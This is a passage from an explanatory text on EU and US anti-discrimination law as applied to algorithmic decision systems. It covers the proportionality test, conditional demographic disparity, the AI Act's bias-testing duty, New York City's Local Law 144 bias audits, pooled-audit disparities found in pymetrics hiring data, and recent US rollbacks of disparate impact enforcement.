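European Union discrimination law forbids much the same conduct as American law but gives engineers fewer numerical standards. It has no counterpart to the four-fifths rule, and courts decide case by case which groups to compare. It also requires more of a firm that has to defend a model. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require the makers of many systems to look for bias before anyone complains.

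### Direct and indirect discrimination

Most of the law is in four directives, which require member states to pass laws that meet a minimum standard. Many countries go further, so a firm operating across Europe faces somewhat different rules in each country. The list of protected characteristics also depends on the field. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, explain that in employment the directives cover race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, including loans, they cover only race or ethnic origin and sex.

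Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic. It resembles disparate treatment, except that a claimant need not prove intent to discriminate. A firm can defend it only under a few exceptions written into the law, such as a genuine occupational requirement, and accuracy is not one of them. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down insurers' use of sex to set premiums as a proxy for factors such as life expectancy and driving behavior.

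Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact. It occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the firm has no objective justification. In one case, police recruits had to be at least 1.70 meters tall. The rule did not mention sex, but it excluded far more women than men, so the Court treated it as indirect discrimination unless the police could justify it.

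### The proportionality test

A claimant starts with evidence that makes discrimination plausible. The burden of proof then moves to the firm, which can dispute that the protected characteristic had anything to do with the outcome, or justify the rule that produced it. To pass the proportionality test, the rule must pursue a legitimate aim, be a suitable means of achieving it, and be necessary, which means that nothing less harmful to the group would achieve the aim.

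The test might apply to the height rule as follows. Recruiting officers who can restrain a suspect is a legitimate aim. Height is a suitable means only if taller recruits are better at it. Even then, the rule is unnecessary if a fitness test would find capable recruits and turn away fewer women.

For a model, the necessity test leads to the same search for alternatives as in the United States, but the burden falls on the firm rather than the plaintiff. In the earlier example, an American plaintiff who objects to model X has to come up with model Y, which is almost as accurate and has a smaller disparity, whereas a European lender has to show that it needed X, which would be hard if Y was easy to find. This is close to the duty to search that Black, Koepke and colleagues want American courts to adopt. Like American courts, European courts have not fixed how much accuracy a firm must give up.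 Weerts and colleagues note that the cases are too few and too varied to settle the test in advance.

Scholars also differ on how demanding the legal test will be for models. Weerts and colleagues warn that a court might accept a model's accuracy on test data as justification for using it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, think purely economic reasons are unlikely to be enough. Accuracy is at best evidence that a model is suitable, and weak evidence when the test data record biased judgments.

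### Why courts set no threshold

The Court of Justice usually describes the disparity it looks for in phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more". When it has relied on figures, they have mostly been stark. In two cases about part-time work, it found enough evidence of discrimination where about 87% of the part-time workers were women. An adviser to the Court wrote in another case that 60% would "probably be quite insufficient".

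*Seymour-Smith* (1999) shows how much the law leaves to judgment. British workers could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The Court did not think the gap looked considerable. The ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.89, which would also pass the four-fifths rule. But the condition excluded 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men, so women were over a third more likely to be excluded.

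The size of the gap that matters can also depend on the facts. The Court has said a smaller disparity may be enough if it has lasted a long time. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, has accepted a lower threshold for minorities such as the Roma.

European courts decide case by case which groups to compare. In *Jyske Finans*, a Danish lender demanded extra identification from a car buyer who was an EU citizen born outside the EU. He argued that the practice favored people of Danish ethnicity, but the EU Court of Justice rejected the comparison because a country of birth does not correspond to one ethnic group. A Swedish court, by contrast, was willing to compare Swedes with everyone else when an employer required fluent Swedish, though it found the requirement justified.

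The comparison also depends on geography. The Court of Justice rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the contested rule applied to all of Germany, but it accepted Bavarian figures for a rule about Bavarian civil servants. An engineer who compares the groups in whatever dataset is available also chooses a geographic scope, perhaps without noticing.

The Court has been reluctant to consider protected characteristics in combination. In *Parris*, it found no discrimination based on the combination of age and sexual orientation because the claimant could not prove discrimination on either ground alone. A lender whose model disadvantaged only Black women might therefore escape liability.

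This flexibility is deliberate, because the directives have to work in many countries and for very different harms. If courts always required statistics, they would favor whichever side could afford better ones and shut out people for whom statistics rarely exist, such as disabled workers. Judges can rely on common sense instead. When a German state gave preference to job applicants who had done military service, the Court could see without statistics that this disadvantaged women, since only men had to serve.

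### The case against automating fairness

Wachter and colleagues conclude that software can't decide whether a system is discriminatory under EU law. A court has to settle how widely the contested rule applies, which group it harms, who is in a comparable situation, how serious the harm is and which evidence to admit. A developer who builds a fixed metric and threshold into a product answers most of these questions in advance, and can choose the answers that suit the firm. They argue that only judges and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to answer them.

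Wachter and colleagues don't want to rely on intuition alone, however. An employee can see who gets promoted, but a customer rarely learns that an algorithm offered someone else a better price. Discrimination by a model may be visible only in statistics that usually only the firm can produce. The researchers therefore propose that firms routinely calculate one standard measure, as an early warning for themselves and as evidence for courts.

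The measure builds on an approach that the Court recommended in *Seymour-Smith* but has not followed consistently. It compares two shares:

*D* = the protected group's share of the people who lose out

*A* = the protected group's share of the people who benefit

There is a demographic disparity if *D* > *A*, which happens exactly when the group's selection rate is lower than everyone else's. In many cases, the Court has looked only at *D* and asked whether women were a large majority of those who lost out. That works tolerably well for a group that makes up half the population, but badly for a minority. Suppose a company has 100 White and 10 Black employees, and denies a bonus to 10 White employees and all 10 Black employees. Black employees are then half of those who lost out, not a majority, even though none of them got the bonus and 90% of White employees got it.

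Conditional demographic disparity, the measure that Wachter and colleagues recommend, compares *D* and *A* among people who are alike in some respect that might justify a difference. Suppose an employer fills two kinds of job:

| | Men applied | Men hired | Women applied | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Office | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 44 | 100 | 26 |

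Overall, women are 57% of the rejected applicants and 37% of those hired, a large disparity. For the warehouse jobs, they are 20% of both the rejected and the hired, and for the office jobs, 80% of both, so the disparity conditional on job type is zero. Women did worse overall because more of them applied for the office jobs, which were harder to get.

Whether that excuses the employer is a legal question. It does not if the employer's recruiters steered women toward the office jobs. As with the regressions used in American cases, the result also depends on what the firm chooses to hold constant. The measure helps a court by showing the disparity before and after an explanation, but someone still has to decide whether the explanation is acceptable. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion by experiment in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination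 Laws*. They trained models under fairness constraints, examined them with this measure, and tentatively concluded that such models can be legally fair "depending on the case at hand and the legal justification".

The argument against automation is right that a metric cannot decide a discrimination case, but this is also true in American law. American lenders still use ratios to decide which models need attention, and European firms could use conditional demographic disparity the same way. European firms have no agency rule of thumb for how large a gap should concern them, however, so a firm that wants to ignore a gap can do so more easily.

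### Why the law is not a decision tree

Weerts and colleagues make a related criticism of engineers who picture the law as a decision tree, with a main rule and branches for exceptions. One of their examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which led the government to resign in January 2021. For years, the tax administration had falsely accused parents of fraud, partly by using a risk model that included Dutch citizenship as an input. Applicants without Dutch citizenship could get higher risk scores, which made officials more likely to investigate them.

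The Dutch Data Protection Authority analyzed the case as indirect discrimination, although the model used nationality explicitly and a decision tree would seem to classify that as direct. The directives do not list nationality as a protected characteristic, so the authority relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and on the requirement in data protection law to process data fairly. Citizenship alone did not determine who could claim the benefit, because foreigners living lawfully in the Netherlands could qualify. The administration could have used a less harmful input that recorded whether an applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered in a Dutch municipality, or the holder of a valid residence permit. The authority found the processing unlawful, but on grounds that an engineer's checklist would probably have missed.

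The case also shows how hard it is to prove that a model discriminated. Parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. European courts can count such secrecy against defendants and shift the burden of proof to them, but parents first have to suspect that a model was involved.

How a disparity should be judged also depends on context. One austerity measure that cut large pensions affected more men than women. An adviser to the Court reasoned that this reflected men's higher pay and did not worsen existing inequality, so the measure needed less justification. A fairness metric assigns the same value to a gap that hurts men and an equal gap that hurts women. Weerts and colleagues would rather have developers justify a particular distribution of benefits and burdens. This is sound advice for a court case but hard to turn into a test that an engineer can run on each new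 version of a model.

### When a proxy makes discrimination direct

A model can still discriminate directly after a protected characteristic is removed from it. In *Dekker* (1990), the European Court of Justice ruled that rejecting a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since pregnancy is inseparable from sex. A firm may keep an input whose use discriminates indirectly if it can show that the use is proportionate, but it usually has to remove an input whose use discriminates directly, however well it predicts.

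Correlation is a poor guide to which inputs make a decision direct discrimination. Suppose an employer's records show a past pregnancy for 40 of 1,000 women and none of 1,000 men. The correlation between that entry and sex is 0.14, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so a test that flags highly correlated inputs would probably miss it, even though everyone with the entry is a woman. Height is much more closely correlated with sex, but the Court treated the police height rule as indirect discrimination because many women are tall and many men are short. A European firm should therefore also check whether anyone outside the protected group could have a given feature.

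Even that question does not always predict whether the Court will treat a rule as direct or indirect discrimination. Employers' bans on visible religious symbols affect only people whose beliefs require them to wear such symbols, but the Court has treated general bans as indirect discrimination. It compared religious employees with everyone else and saw that many religious employees could follow the rule without difficulty. Critics would compare employees whose religion requires certain clothing with those whose religion does not, which makes the discrimination look direct.

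Weerts and colleagues apply this to Amazon's résumé-screening model, which marked down graduates of women's colleges. Attending a women's college is arguably as inseparable from sex as pregnancy is, but they think the Court might still treat the model's behavior as indirect discrimination. The model learned to use this input from the text of old applications, without anyone at Amazon choosing it, so reviewing a list of approved inputs would not have revealed it. A firm that uses such a model has to examine what the model has learned.

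### When mitigation counts as positive action

Europe has its own version of the American dispute over whether a firm may take race or sex into account to reduce a disparity. Positive action is the EU term for measures that help historically disadvantaged groups, from targeted advertising to quotas. The directives allow countries to permit it but do not require it, and the Court has been strict about quotas. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer also considered each candidate's circumstances and could choose the man on that basis. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it ruled that a university could not hire an adequately qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

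Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) apply this to models in *The Neutrality Fallacy*. If a hiring model's scores measure merit, separate thresholds for men and women are unlikely to be lawful. The same goes for any constraint that forces equal selection rates when one group has more qualified candidates, since it works as a hidden quota. A tie-breaker might be lawful if a person reviewed each case and could decide otherwise. For example, the employer could treat scores within 0.05 of each other as equal and prefer the underrepresented sex among those candidates.

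Their main argument is that much mitigation isn't positive action at all. To call a correction a preference, one has to assume that the uncorrected system was neutral, and they argue that this assumption can fail in three places:

- **The data.** A hospital might use past spending to predict who needs care. If one group has had worse access to doctors, spending understates its needs, and choosing a better measure does that group no favors.
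- **The model.** A model may be less accurate for a minority because it saw few examples. Giving those examples more weight can improve its accuracy for them without hurting anyone else.
- **The decision rule.** Austria's employment service used predictions of job seekers' prospects to give less support to those with the worst prospects. Sweden has used such predictions to give the same kind of people more support. Neither policy follows from the predictions.

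The dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, whether it could adjust its algorithm so that dark-skinned and non-Dutch users were recommended as often as others. In 2023, the Institute answered that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act. The Court of Justice has not ruled on such a case.

It is hard to tell a faulty measurement from a real inequality. If women score lower in a hiring model, the old ratings may have been biased, or fewer women may have had the training. Weerts and colleagues concede that the data alone can't show which. A firm that simply equalizes selection rates may overcorrect and create an unlawful quota. It is safer to find evidence of a particular fault, such as research on unequal access to care, and fix it. This means designers work on the target and the data first and adjust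 thresholds only as a last resort.

European law also limits how a firm may close a gap between groups. In *Cresco* (2019), an employer had given some workers a holiday benefit because of their religion. The Court ruled that the employer had to offer the benefit to everyone and could not restore equality by taking it away. A lender would have a weak legal case if it met a fairness constraint by rejecting more people from the favored group, although that may be the easiest solution for a training algorithm to reach.

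### The AI Act's duty to look for bias

The directives forbid discrimination but do not require firms to test for it. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require testing of high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, education, welfare and credit scoring. The duty falls on the provider, the firm that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Providers must have procedures to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The act does not specify a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups.

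A provider can't look for ethnic bias without data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as a special category, along with religion, health and sexual orientation. Firms generally may not process such data. Sex and age are not special categories, so bias by sex or age is easier to test for. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote and widened that exception and took effect on July 27, 2026.

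Under the new Article 4a, a provider of a high-risk system may process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would suffice. It must restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The article extends the permission to firms that use a system (deployers) and to systems that are not high-risk. It adds that this extension "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain allowed only when strictly necessary.

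These safeguards protect people's privacy but can make testing harder. A firm that deletes its data after fixing one model may have to collect it again for the next. The ban on access by other parties could make it difficult to hire an outside auditor. The article also permits firms to use data but does not provide any, and many European firms have never asked their customers about ethnicity.

The European Union postponed the duty while widening the permission. Providers of systems on the act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring tools, now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, and providers of AI in regulated products have until August 2, 2028. A system already on the market before its deadline is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027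 and sell it for years without meeting the new requirements. It is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change.

Equality bodies may eventually benefit most. The amended act lets them obtain a provider's documentation through the authorities that supervise the market, which can demand it from the provider. A rejected applicant supported by an equality body could then learn about tests she could never have seen on her own.

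### How firms are preparing

Lawyers are already advising companies on the new timetable. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists eight changes to prioritize, including the later deadlines and the wider permission to process sensitive data. The briefing is evidence of the advice companies receive, but it doesn't show what they do. Deng and colleagues found companies preparing for the act, but their studies appeared before the postponement.

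The delay gives firms time to collect data and test their systems before they have to. It also gives them a reason to put the work off, since the duty is more than a year away and could change again. Some firms, like Breeze, ask what the law requires without waiting for a deadline. But Breeze asked whether the law allowed it to correct a disparity it already knew about, and a firm that has never measured its disparities would have no reason to ask that.

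## Compliance that leaves discrimination in place

A law can require a firm to measure its disparities without requiring it to reduce them. The firm can then cite an audit or a policy while its applicants fare no better. This is symbolic compliance, in which procedures show attention to a law without changing the outcomes it addresses. The idea comes largely from Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law who studied how American employers responded to the civil rights acts.

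### How procedures come to count as compliance

Title VII prohibits employers from discriminating but doesn't specify how to run a personnel department. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a podcast episode about two of Edelman's articles from the 1990s, employers at first responded in many ways, and some responses then spread between organizations because they succeeded in showing effort. One of the articles is about grievance procedures, which let employees complain to the company about unfair treatment.

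Edelman, Krieger and colleagues argue in *When organizations rule* that grievance procedures and antiharassment policies first become symbols of compliance within organizations, and that courts later defer to them. The researchers call this legal endogeneity, because organizations help decide the meaning of the law that regulates them.

Suppose a company writes a policy against harassment and sends complaints to a manager who hardly ever upholds one. When an employee sues, the company's lawyers show the judge the policy. The judge has seen similar policies at many respectable companies and takes this one as evidence that the company obeys the law. Nobody asks how many complaints the manager upheld. Other companies' lawyers read the decision and recommend the same policy. Everyone involved may believe that the policy works, and at some companies it may.

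In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) identifies three conditions that contribute to symbolic compliance: an ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries, such as lawyers and consultants, who tell firms what the law requires. Fair machine learning seems to remove the second condition, since anyone with the data can calculate an adverse impact ratio. A law that makes firms publish the ratio, as New York City's does, should therefore be harder to satisfy with paperwork.

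### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city passed it in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. As *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year and post the results on its website. The audit reports "impact ratios", the law's name for adverse impact ratios, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

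The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates may ask for a different process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating the law, although it could still be liable under Title VII. The city relies on publicity instead. In theory, candidates will avoid employers with low ratios, and employers will buy fairer tools because they fear lawsuits.

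The law is also ambiguous about which tools it covers. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore buy the same résumé scorer and have different obligations. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and experience needs an audit. One that gives the interview 40% and the score 30% doesn't, unless it lets the score overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and candidates have no formal way to challenge that decision.

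Auditors have discretion too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let them decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may also exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as it discloses the choice.

### What employers published

To find out how employers had responded, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search like job seekers. In October and November 2023, the students looked through the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

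| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had no openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers posted both. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent to applicants by email. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and employers of lower-paid workers may behave differently.

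The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, some may have decided that the definition doesn't cover theirs, and others may be hiding an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but can't establish that it didn't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

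Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But people in the auditing industry told the same research group, in a companion study, that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and removed it before the students began their search. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hide bad results, but selective publication would explain the pattern well.

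A fifth of the ratios were missing even from the published reports, because auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups.

An employer with a bad audit has a reason to keep it private, since a plaintiff could use it in court. Not publishing risks a fine of at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case could cost much more. Their example is weak, since the company settled with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for $365,000, less than the maximum fine for a year. But an employer also has to consider how likely each cost is, and when the study appeared, the researchers knew of no complaint to the city under the law.

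Local Law 144 therefore fits Edelman's account only in part. As in that account, the law is ambiguous, and auditors and lawyers interpret it for employers. But the employers she studied adopted visible procedures because the procedures protected them. A bias audit contains a number that can be used against the employer, so many employers seem to have avoided the audit. "Symbolic compliance" better describes the unknown number of employers that posted a favorable audit and changed nothing.

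### How the city checked

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints but seldom received any. The auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% were misdirected. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

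The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company posted the results. Cornell researchers or the American Civil Liberties Union had already listed all 32 companies as having published audits. The review therefore covered the most forthcoming employers and left out those that had published no audit.

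The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, which isn't very reassuring because it had waited for complaints and received few. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools and better handling of complaints. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found.

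Wright and colleagues had blamed the law for giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. If the comptroller is right, the city could have come closer to the supervision that makes lenders test their models.

### How an average hides disparities in particular jobs

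An employer can also publish an honest audit that misses discrimination. Vendors sell the same kind of tool to many employers, and Local Law 144 lets an employer use an audit that combines its own data with other customers' data. A tool can look fair on average while disadvantaging a group in particular jobs. Suppose a vendor screens candidates for two positions:

| | White applicants | Recommended | Black applicants | Recommended |
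|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 100 | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Finance | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The tool recommends half of each group overall, so the pooled ratio is 1. But in finance the ratio for Black applicants is 0.67, and the difference is statistically significant. A Black applicant for a finance job gains nothing from the tool's higher recommendation rate for Black applicants to warehouse jobs. Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job, as in the earlier example of an employer where most women applied for office jobs.

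*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found hidden disparities in real application records from pymetrics, the vendor whose Audit-AI software presents the four-fifths rule as a legal requirement. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants to these employers play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. An employer that receives thousands of applications is unlikely to look at the rest.

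Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the results for all positions and found no violation of the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues pooled the data and got the same result. They then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. Because testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms by chance, they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

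| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled (White applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Adverse impact ratio, pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |

If Black and Asian applicants for those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the group selected most often, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward. Without the correction for false alarms, the shares of positions with adverse impact rise to 17.6% and 8.5%.

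Bana described the pattern to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, as roughly a model favoring a group for warehouse jobs and disfavoring it for finance jobs. The published results suggest a somewhat different explanation. Only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on White applicants, so large gaps in the opposite direction were rare. Fairer positions probably diluted the bad ones. For example, suppose ten positions each have 100 White and 100 Black applicants. The model recommends half of each group for nine positions, but 50 White and 25 Black applicants for the tenth. The ratio of Black to White recommendation rates is 0.5 for the tenth position but 0.95 for all ten pooled.

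The company tried to remove adverse impact from every model, and outside researchers whom it funded confirmed that it had done so during training for the seven models they inspected. One possible explanation is that a model can pass an adverse impact test on the data used to build it and still fail on the people who later apply.

More than 60% of the applicants in the study did not report belonging to one of the four groups studied, which the researchers think led them to underestimate the problem. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country of residence, and more than half gave no country, so US law may not cover many of these decisions. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the models predicted job performance or whether a fairer model was available, so they establish only the first step of a disparate impact case.

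The records end before Local Law 144 took effect, so they don't show that any audit published under it was misleading. But the city's guidance includes an example in which a vendor's data from several employers seem to be merged before anyone calculates the ratios. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to test each position instead, which is closer to the job-by-job approach of the 1978 federal guidelines. However, many positions will have too few applicants for a reliable result.

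Even an audit of every position would not show what happens to a person who applies to several employers that use the same vendor. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, which is more than expected if the decisions were independent. This is partly because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a bad session can hurt someone's applications to more than one employer.

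For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues examined an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies. Rejections were no more concentrated on the same applicants than chance would predict. But the researchers had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for everyone to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, which may explain some of their repeated rejections.

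### When only some employers comply

If a law lets employers decide whether it covers them, some will apply a fairness constraint and others won't. *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* (Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton, 2021) simulated this situation and found that the public benefit can be far less than proportional to the share of employers that comply. If 60% comply, for example, the public may get far less than 60% of the benefit of full compliance.

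Their simulated market has 50 employers. In each round, 1,250 new applicants arrive, each with a score and a group. Scores in group B average 0.3 standard deviations below those in group A, which may reflect either biased scoring or a real difference in skill. Every applicant picks one employer, each employer hires ten people, and anyone still without a job after ten rounds leaves. Employers that don't comply hire the ten highest scorers. Employers that comply choose the best people within each group, in one of two ways:

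- Under global parity, group B's share of hires matches its share of the whole population.
- Under local parity, it matches group B's share of the people who applied to that employer.

The shortfall arises partly from these rules. A complying employer that hires more people from group B turns away some high scorers from group A. Those applicants then take jobs from members of group B at employers that look only at scores, which offsets part of the gain. In the researchers' illustration, if 20% of employers do not comply, they could block up to half of the possible benefit. The shortfall was larger under global parity.

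Equal selection rates at each employer can lead to segregation when applicants respond to employers' policies. If members of group B learn that complying employers treat them better, they will apply there, while members of group A go elsewhere. A complying employer might then receive 80 applications from group B and 20 from group A, and hire 10% of each group. Its adverse impact ratio would be 1, but eight of its ten hires would come from group B, which may make up only a quarter of applicants in the market. An auditor who sees only that employer's applicants would not detect the segregation.

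Dai and colleagues did not intend their model to be realistic, and an American employer that hired to match group shares this directly would risk breaking Title VII. The simulation is still a useful warning about Local Law 144, whose audits calculate ratios only from people who applied. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. That is lawful, but it may move the problem to other cities.

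### What the records make possible

The best defense of laws like this is that the procedures they require can help later enforcement. An employer that commissions an audit has to find out what its tools do, assign someone to the task and write down the result. Wright and colleagues criticize Local Law 144 but think this is the most likely way for it to change the industry. The comptroller's review supports their view, since staff could find 17 potential violations only because employers had published audits. Bommasani and colleagues likewise depended on a vendor that had kept detailed records and agreed to share them. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

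A disclosure law can be useful without setting a pass mark, as mortgage lending shows. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act doesn't forbid discrimination, but Black and colleagues note that regulators and plaintiffs rely on the data it requires from lenders. Those data describe individual loans, and other laws make lenders liable for discrimination the data reveal. New York's employers, by contrast, publish summaries on their own websites, and no one collects them centrally. A summary of pooled ratios contains only what its author chose to test, as does a lender's memo justifying a disparity.

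Vendors hold most of the underlying data, and Local Law 144 puts no duties on them. Plaintiffs may be able to get some of it through lawsuits. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023, after employers using its products had turned him down for more than 100 positions. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that federal law can treat Workday as an employer, because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do themselves.

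Employers might publish more audits if the law protected them from liability for the results. Wright and colleagues note that no federal agency offers such a safe harbor. A safe harbor would remove a strong reason for hiding a bad audit, but it could also complete the process Edelman describes, because an employer could use the audit as a defense without fixing the tool. A narrower protection could apply only if the employer corrects the problems it finds, like the privilege for lenders' self-tests.

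The city may soon make better use of the records it has. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff, a new division for research and data analysis, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now and decide which records to preserve.

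More staff won't settle which employers the law covers. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. They would also require employers to file audits in a standard format in one place. An inspector who learned that an employer used such a system could then check whether it had filed an audit, without relying on the employer's account of how it makes decisions.

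## What firms do when a duty is weakened or withdrawn

New York City is preparing to enforce its audit law more actively while the federal government gives up much of its own enforcement. If law drives fairness work, the federal changes of 2025 and 2026 should lead firms to test their models less, with the largest drop for decisions that no other law covers. The legal changes are well documented, but so far there is very little evidence about how much firms test.

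### The order to federal agencies

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact law. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), he also told the Attorney General to repeal or amend the disparate impact regulations under Title VI and had officials review pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that relied on the doctrine. *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, says this pushes agencies to drop cases and to ask courts to lift orders the agencies had already won.

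The order did not change the statutes. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that neither a president nor an agency can repeal a law passed by Congress, and that Title VII still expressly includes disparate impact. But a president can change what agencies' staff do. The same article lists the Justice Department, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the CFPB and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which examines banks, among the agencies that have dropped disparate impact. This is a large change for lenders, because the people Black and colleagues interviewed worried more about fair lending exams than about lawsuits.

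### The credit rule and the lawsuits against it

The CFPB went further than declining to enforce and changed the regulation itself. Since 1977, Regulation B had included an "effects test", which could make a neutral lending practice illegal because of its results. The bureau's rule of April 22, 2026, which took effect on July 21, replaced this with a statement that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such test. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

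Under the new rule, a neutral criterion is illegal only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it with that intention. American Banker cites a 2012 case based on effects, in which Luther Burbank Savings, a California bank, settled with the Justice Department over its $400,000 minimum for certain mortgages. The department said the minimum had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic borrowers. A minimum like that would now violate Regulation B only if the bank had used it in order to exclude them.

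Those borrowers could still sue under the Fair Housing Act. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the act covers disparate impact still stands. Someone shut out of a car loan by a similar minimum is in a weaker position. The National Consumer Law Center's guide for consumer lawyers, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), explains that this borrower would have to use state law or persuade a federal court to reject the bureau's reading of the statute. Courts are free to reject it because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they need not defer to an agency's interpretation.

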